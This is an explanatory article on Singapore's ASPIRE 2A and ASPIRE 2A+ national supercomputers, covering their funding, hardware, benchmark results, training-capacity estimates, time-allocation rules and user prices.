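# ASPIRE 2A and ASPIRE 2A+: Singapore's national research supercomputers

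## The centre, the two machines and the money behind them

ASPIRE 2A and ASPIRE 2A+ are supercomputers that the National Supercomputing Centre Singapore (NSCC) runs for the country's researchers. Scientists at universities, public institutes and government agencies, and some in companies, use them for work that would take too long on ordinary computers, such as projecting the climate, simulating materials and training AI models. The American firm Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) built ASPIRE 2A, which began regular operation in July 2023. ASPIRE 2A+, an NVIDIA system meant mainly for AI, had its first users in 2024. Both are in a data centre at the National University of Singapore, and a larger machine, ASPIRE 2B, joined them in June 2026.

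### What a supercomputer is, and why a country shares one

A supercomputer is a large number of fairly ordinary servers, called nodes, that work on one problem together. Each node has its own processors and memory, and a fast network lets the nodes exchange results as they work. In a weather model, for example, programmers divide the atmosphere into boxes and give each node a block of them. After every time step, each node needs the latest values from the edges of the neighbouring blocks, and if those arrive late, expensive processors sit idle.

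The processors come in two main kinds. A CPU (central processing unit) usually has up to a few dozen cores, each of which can follow its own complicated sequence of instructions. A GPU (graphics processing unit) has thousands of simpler units that apply the same operation to many numbers at once. Training a neural network consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, which GPUs do very well. Some simulations also suit GPUs once somebody has rewritten the software, but much scientific code still runs only on CPUs.

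Flops, or floating-point operations per second, measure how fast these machines add and multiply numbers with a decimal point. One petaflops is 10^15, or a million billion, of these operations per second. At the machines' launch, Heng Swee Keat, then deputy prime minister, equated 8,200 petaflops with 82 million laptops (Heng (2024), in *DPM Heng Swee Keat at the Launch of the National Supercomputing Centre*), or 10,000 laptops per petaflops. Five years earlier he had equated 15 to 20 petaflops with one million laptops, or at least 50,000 per petaflops. Laptops got faster in between, but the comparison gives only a rough sense of scale. The petaflops figure also depends on how many digits each number carries, which matters a great deal for ASPIRE 2A+.

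A machine of this size costs tens of millions of dollars, needs special cooling and staff, and is out of date within a decade. Few laboratories could keep one busy all year, but many need a large share of one for a few weeks. Singapore's government was early to accept this argument for sharing. According to NSCC Singapore's *History of NSCC and Singapore Supercomputing*, the National Computer Board proposed a government-funded facility for shared computing. The resulting centre started with S$40 million and installed its first supercomputer in January 1988.

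The more recent case for public money was based on national problems. When Heng, as finance minister, announced an upgrade in March 2019, he cited predicting local weather, cooling a tropical city, planning its traffic and keeping pace with research partners abroad, according to Computer Weekly's *Singapore invests S$200m to upgrade supercomputing capabilities* (2019). He also mentioned Keppel, a company working with NSCC on the design of its rigs and vessels. By the 2024 launch, generative AI and large language models were near the top of his list.

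### Who funds, hosts and steers NSCC

NSCC dates from 2015. Its founding stakeholders were the Agency for Science, Technology and Research (A*STAR), which is the government's main research agency, and three universities: the National University of Singapore, Nanyang Technological University and the Singapore University of Technology and Design. A marine technology centre joined in October 2019, and the National Environment Agency, whose climate scientists are among NSCC's heaviest users, joined in January 2020.

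The National Research Foundation (NRF), a department in the Prime Minister's Office, sets research policy and funds NSCC, while the research agency hosts and administers it. For the 2019 grant, NRF chairman Heng announced the funds in March, and NSCC received its letter of award from the agency on 1 October, as NSCC Singapore records. Heng chaired the NRF alongside his ministerial posts and announced both of the large grants described below.

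A steering committee oversees the centre. Peter Ho chaired it when NSCC ordered ASPIRE 2A in 2021, and Quek Gim Pew had succeeded him by February 2023. Quek also co-chairs the committee for Singapore's national quantum strategy, according to NSCC Singapore's *Mr. Quek Gim Pew*, and NSCC's later plans closely link supercomputers and quantum computers. Tan Tin Wee was chief executive until 2024, when Terence Hung took over.

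ASPIRE stands for Advanced Supercomputer for Petascale Innovation, Research and Enterprise. "Petascale" means a speed of at least one petaflops. The last three nouns also appear in the name of the government's five-year Research, Innovation and Enterprise (RIE) plans.

### From ASPIRE 1 to the launch of 2024

Fujitsu built the first machine, ASPIRE 1. It had 1,288 nodes, 128 of them with GPUs, and a speed of 1.01 petaflops, according to OpenGov Asia's *Singapore's first national Petascale computing facility named ASPIRE 1*. It came online in 2016 and placed 115th that November in the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest computers. NSCC added six NVIDIA servers for AI in 2018 and a small separate system for climate research in 2020. Even so, ASPIRE 1 was running close to full capacity by the time its replacement was on order.

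NSCC announced that order in April 2021. HPE was to supply nearly 900 nodes and up to 10 petaflops, and the centre expected the machine to be working by early 2022 (NSCC Singapore's *Singapore's newest national supercomputer on track* (2021)), but it missed that date. In October 2022 NSCC began taking applications for early use, limited to moving software across, tuning it and running tests, and promised applicants access "once the system is ready" (NSCC Singapore's *Call for Early Use of ASPIRE 2A*). The hardware was complete enough by then for a speed test, and in November 2022 ASPIRE 2A entered the TOP500 as two entries, with its GPU part ranked 167th and its CPU part 275th.

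At the end of February 2023, NSCC announced that it had commissioned the machine and would open the first official call for projects in the second quarter, according to APAC CIOOutlook's *Singapore's national supercomputer to be used in student education* (2023). Early-use allocations ran until 30 June, and regular operation began in July 2023, well over a year behind the original schedule. NSCC switched off ASPIRE 1 on 31 August, giving users about two months with both machines in regular service.

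Sources therefore date ASPIRE 2A differently. NSCC Singapore's *10 Years with NSCC* puts its construction and first ranking under 2022 and the start of operations, the date that mattered to researchers with projects to run, in July 2023. Heng officially launched it together with ASPIRE 2A+ on 25 October 2024, which is why some reports give 2024 for both. Asia News Network's *Singapore launches new AI supercomputer to boost climate, healthcare research*, for example, describes them as "supercomputers launched in 2024". This is the correct year for the ceremony, but it is misleading for ASPIRE 2A, which had already been running for fifteen months. In March 2024 the chief executive reported 4,400 users and 500 projects on it (Tan (2024), in *e-Science Activities in Singapore*).

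The start of ASPIRE 2A+ is harder to date. In the same March presentation, Tan still listed it as a future upgrade. NSCC ran a workshop to preview the "upcoming" resource at a conference from 25 to 27 June 2024, according to the June issue of NSCC Singapore's *NewsBytes* (2024). In the August issue of NSCC Singapore's *NewsBytes* (2024), the centre justified new allocation rules by "the launch of the additional ASPIRE 2A+ system", which could mean the machine was open or about to open. The machine was in use by the October ceremony. Heng described government researchers who were already training a language model on its GPUs, and Frontier Enterprise's *Singapore advances AI with launch of supercomputer at NUS* mentions users from the national language-model programme and from quantum engineering. The first users must have started between late June and late October 2024, unless NSCC let in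 a few testers before the workshop.

A cybersecurity incident hit ASPIRE 2A on 22 May 2026, and NSCC isolated the system. Tan See Leng, the minister for trade and industry, said investigators had found no evidence that data was taken or compromised, though the government will not release their reports (*Written reply to PQ on release of investigation reports into cybersecurity incidents*). NSCC finished maintenance on ASPIRE 2A on 8 June and made every user reset their passwords and login keys (NSCC Singapore, *Change to SSH Access Method for ASPIRE 2A and ASPIRE 2A+ System*, 2026). ASPIRE 2B launched the same day. On 11 August, NSCC had to shut down both older machines to protect them from the heat because the data centre was short of chilled water (NSCC Singapore, *Email Delivery Issue to NSCC Helpdesk*, 2026).

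### Two grants and one published price

The money for ASPIRE 2A came from a grant that Heng announced in the March 2019 speech. He committed S$200 million, then about US$150 million, from the NRF under the RIE2020 plan, the S$19 billion research budget for the five years to 2020. He promised that the grant would provide 15 to 20 petaflops of computing. OpenGov Asia (2019) reported from the conference that it was also meant to improve the speed and quality of the network through which universities and institutes reach the computers. NSCC received the grant as a five-year award.

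Only one large purchase from that sum has a public price. On 27 April 2021, HPE announced that it had won a S$40 million contract, funded by the 2019 investment, to build the new supercomputer (Hewlett Packard Enterprise (2021)). The tender also covered upgrades to national storage and to the research network, according to *Singapore's Newest National Supercomputer on Track* (2021) by SingAREN, which operates the network. ASPIRE 2A itself therefore took at most a fifth of the grant. NSCC does not seem to have published an account of the other S$160 million, which presumably had to cover staff, electricity and further equipment.

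The second grant causes more confusion. Heng announced the S$270 million for NSCC at the ceremony for ASPIRE 2A and 2A+, so it is easily mistaken for the cost of those two machines. Asian Scientist's *NSCC Singapore Launches Latest Supercomputers To Advance Research* (2024) opens with the grant and moves on to the launch without first saying what the grant would buy. VnExpress' *Singapore spends $270M on AI infrastructure, human resources* (2024) describes the purpose correctly but gives the sum in US dollars, which overstates it by roughly a third.

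NSCC Singapore's *New S$270 Million Grant to Boost National Supercomputing Infrastructure* (2024) states that the grant will fund the supercomputer "to follow 2A+", training, and partnerships with centres abroad, including those in Japan and Finland. That supercomputer became ASPIRE 2B, which NSCC expected in the second half of 2025 but launched in June 2026, at least five months late.

Neither NSCC nor the NRF nor NVIDIA appears to have published a price for ASPIRE 2A+, and the launch release gives none for either machine. The most likely source of the money is the S$200 million grant of 2019. When NSCC ordered ASPIRE 2A, it said the machine was the first of a series to be installed in phases until 2025, and that the grant covered the whole upgrade. Counted from October 2019, the grant's five years ended just as ASPIRE 2A+ opened. The newspaper article *$270m boost to nurture specialists,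 build next-gen supercomputers* (Chia, 2024) also describes the S$270 million as the NRF's "second tranche" of funding for supercomputers, after the S$200 million of 2019. If there were only two tranches and the second was for later machines, the first must have paid for ASPIRE 2A+. This is an inference from dates and a journalist's phrase, however, and the NRF could have bought an AI system from another of its budgets.

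### What Singapore got for the promise of 2019

Whether Singapore got Heng's 15 to 20 petaflops depends on the date and on which measure of speed is used. TOP500 lists two speeds for each system, a theoretical peak and the speed reached on a standard test. The two parts of ASPIRE 2A have a combined peak of 9.6 petaflops and a combined test speed of 5.9. In mid-2023, more than four years after the speech, Singapore's researchers therefore had at most two thirds of the 15 petaflops. The gain over ASPIRE 1 was also a little smaller than advertised. NSCC and HPE advertised an eightfold gain in 2021, NSCC spoke of "almost seven times" ASPIRE 1 in 2023, and the ratio on the test is just under six.

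ASPIRE 2A+ raised the total to about 31 petaflops at peak and 20 on the test. By late 2024, NSCC's peak capacity had therefore passed the range promised in the 2019 speech, and its total on the test had reached the top of that range. Reports of the speech give no deadline, but the capacity came on time under the timetable NSCC adopted later, which had phases until 2025.

But about 70 per cent of it, on either measure, is in ASPIRE 2A+, which was made for GPU work. The weather, heat and traffic models that Heng used to justify the spending in 2019 benefit from that share only if their software can run on GPUs. For code that needs CPUs, the upgrade was only the CPU part of ASPIRE 2A, which reached 2.6 petaflops on the test, compared with 1.0 for all of ASPIRE 1.

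## How the machines are built and how much they can compute

ASPIRE 2A serves researchers who run very different programs, so NSCC bought several kinds of node. Most are plain CPU servers, each with two 64-core AMD processors and 512 GB of memory, or 4 GB per core. Sixteen large-memory nodes have the same processors but 2 or 4 TB of memory, for problems that are hard to split up. Sixteen high-frequency nodes have half as many cores but a higher clock speed, which helps software that does most of its steps one after another.

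The remaining 82 nodes have NVIDIA A100 GPUs with 40 GB of memory each. Eighteen of these are "AI nodes", which have their own job queue and 12 or 14 TB of flash storage inside the server to keep training data close to the GPUs. The node counts below come from NSCC Singapore's *System Specifications* and, for the high-frequency nodes, from its *About ASPIRE2A*.

| Node type | Nodes | CPU cores per node | A100s per node | CPU cores in all | A100s in all |
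|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CPU | 768 | 128 | 0 | 98,304 | 0 |
| Large-memory | 16 | 128 | 0 | 2,048 | 0 |
| GPU | 64 | 64 | 4 | 4,096 | 256 |
| AI, four GPUs | 12 | 64 | 4 | 768 | 48 |
| AI, eight GPUs | 6 | 128 | 8 | 768 | 48 |
| **Subtotal** | **866** | | | **105,984** | **352** |
| High-frequency | 16 | 64 | 0 | 1,024 | 0 |

The subtotal is the 105,984 cores that NSCC publishes for the machine. It includes 5,632 cores in the GPU nodes, which mainly keep the GPUs supplied with work, and leaves out the high-frequency nodes. A researcher whose program runs only on CPUs therefore shares 101,376 cores with other users. NSCC also describes the machine as "800 compute nodes with 105,984 cores", but the two figures cover different sets of nodes. The 800 nodes are those without GPUs, while the core count covers most of those plus the GPU nodes.

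### Network, storage and cooling on ASPIRE 2A

HPE's Slingshot network links all the nodes. A CPU node has one connection of 100 gigabits per second (Gb/s) and a GPU node has two. The switches are arranged in groups, in a layout called a "dragonfly". Each switch has a direct cable to every other switch in its group, and each group has a direct cable to every other group. A message taking the direct route to another group needs at most one hop inside its own group, one between groups and one inside the destination group. This keeps delays short and reduces the need for expensive long optical cables. However, heavy traffic between two groups can fill their direct link, and the switches then have to send some of it through a third group.

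The machine has two main storage systems. Running jobs read from and write to a 10-petabyte (PB) scratch system, which NSCC rates at up to 500 gigabytes per second (GB/s). At that speed, the machine could save all 476 TB of its memory in about 16 minutes. Each user may keep up to 100 TB on scratch, but NSCC deletes files there after 30 days. Results that people want to keep go to a separate 25 PB system for home and project directories. Files on that system that nobody has opened for some time are moved to tape by software, so an old dataset can take a while to retrieve.

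Water cools the main cabinets by flowing through cold plates, which are metal blocks that sit directly on the processors. This lets HPE pack the nodes very densely, with four CPU nodes on each blade, so the 768 standard nodes need only 192 blades. In warm-water cooling, the water can enter well above the temperature of ordinary chilled water, so a data centre can shed the heat outdoors with little or no refrigeration. This is harder in Singapore, where the air is hot and humid all year. NSCC Singapore's *ASPIRE 2A* describes the machine as one of the first known warm-water-cooled systems in the tropics.

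ASPIRE 2A's AI nodes, large-memory nodes and storage, however, are in air-cooled racks, as is all of ASPIRE 2A+. Air cooling at this scale usually depends on chilled water. That is probably why the chilled-water shortage in August 2026 stopped both machines, since even the water-cooled nodes are of little use without their storage.

### ASPIRE 2A+: forty identical servers

ASPIRE 2A+ is much more uniform. It is a DGX SuperPOD, NVIDIA's standard design for an AI cluster, and consists of 40 DGX H100 servers. Each has eight H100 GPUs with 80 GB of memory apiece, two 56-core Intel processors and 2 TB of main memory. The whole machine has 320 GPUs but only 4,480 CPU cores, less than a twentieth as many as ASPIRE 2A.

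Two networks connect the GPUs. Inside a server, NVIDIA's NVLink lets any GPU exchange data with any other at 900 GB/s, counting both directions. Servers are connected by InfiniBand, a type of network common in supercomputers, and each GPU has its own 400 Gb/s InfiniBand card, according to NSCC Singapore's *System Specifications* for this machine. That is 50 GB/s each way, or 100 GB/s counting both directions, about a ninth of the NVLink speed. Each GPU's InfiniBand speed is eight times what a GPU gets on ASPIRE 2A, where the four GPUs of a node share 200 Gb/s.

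NSCC Singapore's *About ASPIRE2A+* describes the InfiniBand layout as a "rail optimized, full fat-tree topology". In a fat tree, the servers plug into a lower layer of switches, and an upper layer connects those switches to each other. "Full" means that the upper links have as much capacity as the lower ones, so all the servers can send at top speed at once. "Rail optimized" means that the first GPU of every server connects to one set of switches, the second GPU to another set, and so on up to the eighth.

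ASPIRE 2A+ has less scratch storage than ASPIRE 2A, at 2.5 PB, but it is all flash. Training programs tend to read many small pieces of data in random order, which flash does far better than spinning disks. Each user again has a quota of 100 TB, so 25 users at their limit would fill the scratch storage. Another 27.5 PB of disk storage holds home and project files, and each server has its own 28 TB of flash.

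### Why training needs these links and most simulations do not

A common method for training a language model uses about 16 bytes of memory for each parameter, one of the adjustable numbers that make up the model. Those bytes store the parameter's value, the latest correction to it, and running averages of past corrections. A model with 8 billion parameters therefore needs about 128 GB, more than one H100 can hold, so it is split across the eight GPUs of a server. Each GPU multiplies its own slice of the model's tables. Several times in every layer of the network, the eight GPUs must combine their partial results over NVLink before any of them can continue.

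The other 39 servers hold copies of the same model and work on different text. At the end of each training step, every copy has its own corrections, which the servers must average to keep the copies identical. At two bytes per parameter, the corrections amount to 16 GB per copy, or 2 GB per GPU. The usual averaging method makes each GPU send about twice its share, or about 4 GB, which takes 0.08 seconds at 50 GB/s. The third GPU in one server needs to exchange data only with the third GPUs in the others, because they hold the same slice of the model. The rail layout connects those GPUs to shared switches, so most of the traffic doesn't need to pass through the upper levels of the tree.

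If each step covers 4 million tokens (words or pieces of words), the computing takes about 1.5 seconds, assuming the GPUs reach 40 per cent of their peak speed. Averaging adds about 5 per cent, though software can reduce this delay by starting to send data before the computing has finished. On ASPIRE 2A's A100s, the same step would need about 4.4 seconds of computing and 1.3 seconds of averaging. The older machine can train such a model, but its GPUs would spend much more of their time waiting for the network.

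A weather or fluid simulation on CPUs sends far less, because the nodes exchange only the edges of their blocks. In a block of 256 by 256 by 256 cells, the outermost layer contains about 2 per cent of the cells. With one 8-byte number per cell, that is 3 megabytes, which a 100 Gb/s link can carry in a quarter of a millisecond. The delay before a message arrives often matters more than the capacity of the link. Many other users run hundreds of small, separate calculations that exchange no data, so the network hardly matters to them.

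The speed of memory inside the node usually limits a simulation, because the processor does only one or two operations with each number it fetches and then has to wait for the next. Linpack, the test behind the TOP500 ranking, reuses every number many times, so its results don't show this limit. A second test, HPCG, solves equations in which each unknown depends on only a few neighbours, as in many physical models. The CPU part of ASPIRE 2A reached 52 teraflops (0.052 petaflops) on HPCG, 2 per cent of its Linpack speed, according to TOP500's *ASPIRE 2A (CPU Partition)*. Real programs vary a lot, but a climate modeller would be wise to plan with a speed closer to the HPCG figure.

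### Precision, peak speed and measured speed

Computers store numbers with decimal points in a fixed number of bits. The 64-bit format, FP64, keeps about 16 significant digits. Long simulations often need that many because small rounding errors can build up over millions of steps. BF16 uses 16 bits and keeps only two or three digits, and FP8 keeps even fewer. This low precision works well for neural networks because training consists of a huge number of small, noisy corrections. Shorter numbers also take less memory and need simpler circuits, so a chip can process many more of them at once.

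The H100's peak speed depends heavily on the number format. NVIDIA rates the chip at 67 teraflops in FP64, 989 in BF16 and 1,979 in FP8, all using its tensor cores, which are circuits that multiply small tables of numbers in one go. The 320 GPUs together therefore have a peak of 21 petaflops in FP64, 316 in BF16 and 633 in FP8. NSCC's user guide lists a "compute performance" of 32 petaflops in FP8, which is more than the 20 petaflops in its launch release but applies to only one of the 40 servers. The 32-petaflop figure also assumes that the chip skips half of the numbers in one of the tables because they are zero. Without that shortcut, it would be 16 petaflops.

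TOP500 uses FP64 for everything. It calculates the theoretical peak, Rpeak, from the advertised clock rate of the processors. For the CPU part of ASPIRE 2A, 98,304 cores at 2 billion cycles per second and 16 operations per cycle come to 3.1 petaflops. The measured speed, Rmax, comes from Linpack, which solves a very large set of simultaneous equations. TOP500 lists these results:

| Part of the system | Rmax (petaflops) | Rpeak (petaflops) | Share of peak reached |
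|---|---|---|---|
| ASPIRE 2A, CPU part | 2.58 | 3.11 | 83% |
| ASPIRE 2A, GPU part | 3.33 | 6.48 | 51% |
| ASPIRE 2A+ | 14.20 | 21.73 | 65% |

The "10 petaflops" that NSCC advertises for ASPIRE 2A is the sum of its two peaks, 9.6 petaflops, rounded up. At the launch of ASPIRE 2A+, NSCC estimated 20 petaflops and specified FP64 on tensor cores, so this is the 21.7-petaflop peak rounded down. Both figures are FP64 peaks, so it is fair to compare them, but they are a poor guide to AI performance. In BF16, ASPIRE 2A's A100s have a peak of about 110 petaflops, so ASPIRE 2A+ is roughly three times as fast for training, not counting any advantage from its network.

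The 51 per cent for the GPU part of ASPIRE 2A is low. Thailand's LANTA has the same processors and model of GPU, and its core count in TOP500 (2026) implies 704 GPUs, exactly twice as many. It reached 8.15 petaflops, or 11.6 teraflops per GPU, compared with 9.5 for ASPIRE 2A. LANTA has a newer version of Slingshot, which may account for much of the gap. NSCC's result also covers three kinds of node, and Linpack tends to run at the speed of the slowest nodes.

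The two machines solved test problems of very different sizes. Solving n equations takes about two thirds of n³ operations. The CPU part of ASPIRE 2A solved 4.6 million equations, which must have taken almost seven hours at its measured speed. ASPIRE 2A+ solved 1.7 million, nearly as many as fit in the memory of its GPUs, in less than four minutes.

### Ranks and power

The CPU part of ASPIRE 2A first appeared on the TOP500 in June 2022, at 247th, before NSCC opened it to users. By November 2022 it had fallen to 275th, while the GPU part ranked 167th. ASPIRE 2A+ entered at 90th in November 2024 and fell 16 to 19 places on each later list (TOP500), reaching 143rd in June 2026 (TOP500, 2026). It was then four places below Hopper, a GPU machine that belongs to the National University of Singapore.

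The November 2026 list had only 27 new systems, the fewest ever (TOP500, 2026). ASPIRE 2A+ should therefore still have been in the top 170, unless the owners of slower machines had upgraded them. The GPU part of ASPIRE 2A was probably still on the list too, since a slightly lower score was enough for 410th place in June. The CPU part was last recorded at 473rd in June 2025. It had dropped out by June 2026, when the minimum score was 2.66 petaflops (TOP500 *Highlights*, 2026), just above the CPU part's 2.58.

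TOP500 lists no power draw for either machine, but it can be estimated roughly from similar systems. Taiwan's Nano 5 uses 425 kilowatts (kW), and its core count corresponds to 35 DGX H100 servers, so the 40 in ASPIRE 2A+ would need about 490 kW. Ceres, a DGX H100 system in Sweden, draws 278 kW for 11.3 petaflops, which would put ASPIRE 2A+ nearer 350 kW. The GPU part of ASPIRE 2A may draw about 155 kW, half of LANTA's 310 kW. The closest match for the CPU part is LUMI-C in Finland, which uses a faster processor model from the same AMD series. At LUMI-C's power per core, the CPU part would draw about 610 kW, though the real figure is probably somewhat lower. Even so, the CPU part must use several times as much electricity as the GPU part, for a lower Linpack score. According to TOP500, the GPU part of ASPIRE 2B alone draws 1,658 kW.

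### How large a model ASPIRE 2A+ can train

Training programs never reach a GPU's peak speed, but it is reasonable to assume that a well-tuned program reaches 40 per cent of it. At that rate, the 320 H100s carry out 320 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4, or about 1.27 × 10^17, operations per second, which is about 1.1 × 10^22 per day.

By a standard rule of thumb, training a language model takes six operations per parameter per token. Two are for producing a prediction, because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, and about four more are for working out the corrections. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (8 × 10^9) × 10^12, or 4.8 × 10^22, operations. ASPIRE 2A+ could do this in four to five days if one team had the entire machine and nothing failed. With a tenth of the GPUs, a more realistic share on a national facility, training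 would take about six weeks.

Further training of an existing model takes much less computation. On the same assumptions, training a 70-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens of new text would take about nine hours on the whole machine, or about four days on a tenth of it.

The leading AI companies use much larger machines. Colossus, which belongs to Elon Musk's company xAI, had 200,000 AI chips, according to Tech Wire Asia (2026), which cites the research group Epoch AI. That is 625 times as many as ASPIRE 2A+ has. Colossus was the fastest AI supercomputer in Epoch AI's data as of March 2025. If its chips are about as fast as H100s, it could train the 8-billion-parameter model in roughly ten minutes, and ASPIRE 2A+ would need about 150 years to match a three-month run on it. Epoch AI also found that the performance of AI supercomputers had doubled every nine months since 2019. If that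 pace has held, the largest machine at the end of 2026 is about five times as fast as Colossus was in March 2025.

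## Who may use the machines, how time is allocated and what it costs

Researchers at Singapore's universities, polytechnics, public institutes and government agencies can use both machines, and so can companies. Staff and students at ten institutions can open accounts themselves online, while everyone else applies for an account and waits up to three working days. Hospital researchers can apply too, and NSCC has helped two public hospital groups install their own small systems. An account comes with little computing time because NSCC gives almost all of the machines' time to approved projects.

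Published counts of users run from 700 to 9,000. Tan Tin Wee gave a figure of 4,400 users "hosted" on ASPIRE 2A in March 2024. Teo (2026), the minister for digital development, cited over 700 active users and a wider group of around 9,000 in *Opening Address by Minister Josephine Teo at National Supercomputing Centre (NSCC)'s Launch*. Press reports disagree about who the 9,000 are. The Straits Times calls them "public researchers", but TechNode Global's *Singapore unveils AI supercomputer to advance climate healthcare studies* (2026) includes students and people from industry among them.

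The figures are consistent if 4,400 and 9,000 are the numbers of account holders and 700 is the number of people who had recently run something. Many account holders may have logged in for a course and never returned. But NSCC doesn't seem to define "active", so the counts can't show whether use has grown. The project counts are also hard to compare, because Teo's total of over 1,500 "since 2024" may include some of the 500 that Tan had reported by March of that year.

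### From application to award

Researchers apply for large amounts of time through a "call for projects", which NSCC opens twice a year for about four weeks. Anyone who missed the 29 April 2026 deadline had to wait for the autumn call, whose projects start on 2 January 2027, according to the provisional timetable in NSCC Singapore's *NSCC Calls for Projects* (2026).

In the application, the lead researcher describes the project, its funding and its expected results, and forecasts the computing time and storage it will need each quarter until it ends. The application must also include a computing budget, calculated at the commercial cloud prices in the institution's existing contracts, so that a team NSCC turns down should have enough money to rent computers elsewhere. The institution's research office, which administers its grants, checks the application before it goes any further.

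The Strategic Resource Allocation Committee (SRAC) makes the decision. Five of its eight members are NRF officials, according to NSCC Singapore's *Strategic Resource Allocation Committee (SRAC)*. The others are the chairman, who comes from the Singapore Institute of Technology, an A*STAR scientist and the head of a private company. The committee judges each project on national priority, complexity and track record. Complexity means the ability to use a lot of hardware at once effectively, and jobs should routinely use at least 4 GPUs or 256 CPU cores. Track record means how closely a researcher's past use matched the forecasts.

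In September 2025, the call was open only to projects with approved RIE funding and a sufficient computing budget, according to NSCC Singapore's *Call for Projects Information and Instructions* (2025). Under the slightly looser current rules, in NSCC Singapore's *Strategic Resource Allocation Policy, Pricing & FAQ* (2026), such projects may get priority.

Each project receives either everything it requested, for as long as it runs, or nothing. Under the 2026 rules, a three-year project gets three years without having to renew, although NSCC's older help pages still list a one-year term. This certainty helps teams hire people and plan long series of simulations. But each award ties up capacity for years, and SRAC can't make room for more projects by trimming requests.

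### How NSCC divides the time

In his March 2024 presentation, Tan described NSCC as "open to all Singapore researchers". Six months later, NSCC introduced the policy that reserves most of the time for nationally funded projects. It revised the other shares in July 2026:

| Category | Who decides | Before July 2026 | Since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIE-funded projects | SRAC | 60% | 60% |
| Institutional | Universities and other institutes | 7.5% | 20% |
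| Projects without RIE funding | NSCC | 15% | 10% |
| Research on supercomputing itself | NSCC | 7.5% | 5% |
| Training and promotion | NSCC | 5% | 2.5% |
| Small firms and start-ups | Government agencies | 5% | 2.5% |

The current shares apply separately to CPU cores, A100s and H100s, and SRAC can change them. On ASPIRE 2B, RIE-funded projects get 70 per cent, institutions get 20 per cent and projects without RIE funding get 10 per cent, leaving none for the other groups.

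The old 7.5 per cent allocation was only for young investigators, whose projects might lose to national ones in open competition. They now share the larger institutional category with their colleagues. Md Nur reports in *Singapore adds supercomputing muscle for applied AI work* that the new category should give universities access to the machines outside RIE programmes and reduce their need to buy their own expensive equipment.

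The extra 12.5 percentage points for institutions came entirely from the categories in the bottom four rows of the table. On ASPIRE 2A+, all of Singapore's small firms and start-ups now share the equivalent of eight GPUs, or one server, while institutions have the equivalent of 64.

### Personal quotas and the job queue

NSCC charges for computing time in service units (SU). The hourly rate is 1 SU for a CPU core, 64 SU for an A100 GPU and 128 SU for an H100 GPU. Each GPU's rate includes a fixed number of CPU cores and some memory.

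New users at A*STAR and the three founding universities automatically receive 100,000 SU on ASPIRE 2A, enough to run a standard 128-core node for about a month or one A100 for 65 days. Users at other universities and at polytechnics receive 10,000 SU, enough to run one A100 for six and a half days. These personal quotas are for training and small experiments, and NSCC never tops them up. ASPIRE 2A+ has no personal quotas, so only members of approved projects can use its H100s.

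To run a program on ASPIRE 2A, a user submits a job using a short script that states how many cores or GPUs the program needs and for how long. Scheduling software sorts jobs by size and starts each one when enough suitable nodes are free. A user may normally have up to 100 jobs in the system, according to NSCC Singapore's *FAQs* for the machine.

Most jobs must finish within 24 hours, which regularly frees nodes for waiting jobs. Special queues let smaller jobs run for up to 120 hours. A user can run two long CPU jobs at a time, using up to 128 cores in total, while a long GPU job can use up to 64 A100s.

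A simulation that needs 2,048 cores for a week therefore has to run as at least seven separate jobs. The program must save checkpoints, which are copies of its complete state, so that each job can continue where the last one stopped. Checkpoints also protect against crashes, since a program that saves one every hour loses at most an hour of work. Each new job may have to wait in the queue, so the whole simulation can take much longer than a week to finish.

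Users also benefit from estimating running times accurately. When a job starts, the accounting system deducts service units for all the time requested, and it refunds the unused part only when the job ends. A user who requests 50 hours for a 10-hour job can't use the extra 40 hours' worth of units until it finishes, which may put other jobs on hold.

After the cyberattack of May 2026, NSCC Singapore stopped accepting login keys on both machines. These keys let one computer connect to another without a typed password, so groups that automate their work had to change any script that relied on them.

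### What an hour costs

The prices below, in Singapore dollars before sales tax, took effect on 1 July 2026. A card-hour is the use of one GPU for one hour.

| Resource | RIE-funded, before July 2026 | RIE-funded and institutional | Other projects, data shared | Other projects, data private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPU core-hour | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.008 | 0.011 |
| A100 card-hour | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
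| H100 card-hour | 1.26 | 0.98 | 1.23 | 1.84 |
| Storage, GB per month | 0.021 | 0.021 | 0.027 | 0.027 |

Projects funded by industry or government agencies fall into the last two columns. They pay a quarter to a third more for computing than RIE projects do if they share their data, and nearly twice as much if they don't. NSCC set this price difference to encourage sharing. For RIE projects, the price of using an A100 fell by 44 per cent in July and that of using an H100 by 22 per cent, while the price of CPU time stayed the same.

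All of these GPU prices are well below market rates. In mid-October 2026, an index of actual H100 rentals was at US$2.74 an hour and the median advertised price was US$3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The research firm SemiAnalysis had put the spot price at US$2.82 in March. At about S$1.30 to the US dollar, US$2.74 is S$3.56, so an RIE project on ASPIRE 2A+ pays a little over a quarter of the market rate, and a company that keeps its data private pays about half.

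### Paying for the forecast

NSCC charges a project for the time its team forecast for the quarter or the time the team used, whichever is greater. Researchers can revise a forecast up to one month before the quarter begins. NSCC sends the bills to research offices every six months.

Suppose a team trains a model on 64 of the H100s for six days. It uses 64 × 144 = 9,216 card-hours, or 1,179,648 SU, which costs S$9,032 at the RIE rate. But if the team had forecast 12,000 card-hours for the quarter, it would owe S$11,760, or S$1.28 for each card-hour it used. The same run would cost about S$33,000 at the October market price. A team that budgeted at commercial rates should have money left over to spend on more computing or, if its funder agrees, on something else.

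Until 2026, teams with a new project had a grace period of two quarters, in which they paid only for the hours they used and could carry unused hours forward as far as the third quarter. This helped teams that still had to recruit someone or prepare their data. NSCC has abolished the grace period, so a team whose new researcher arrives late pays for hours it doesn't use unless it lowers its forecast in time.

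If a project consistently uses less than half of its forecast over six months, NSCC may also take back its remaining time. The team in the example used 77 per cent, so this wouldn't apply to it, though deviations from a forecast can count against a researcher's next application. The rules don't mention any credit for outages, although ASPIRE 2A was closed for more than two weeks after the cyberattack.

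### How much of the cost the fees recover

The NRF requires NSCC to charge for computing, partly for "cost recovery" and partly to encourage responsible use. If all 320 H100s were busy all year at the RIE rate, NSCC would earn 320 × 8,760 × S$0.98, or about S$2.7 million. Selling a tenth of the hours at the highest price would raise this only to about S$3 million.

That probably covers the electricity. At the 350 to 490 kilowatts estimated earlier and an assumed S$0.25 per kilowatt-hour, ASPIRE 2A+ would use S$0.8 million to S$1.1 million of electricity a year, excluding cooling. The rest would have to pay for staff, maintenance and the data centre before any of it went towards the machine, whose price is unknown.

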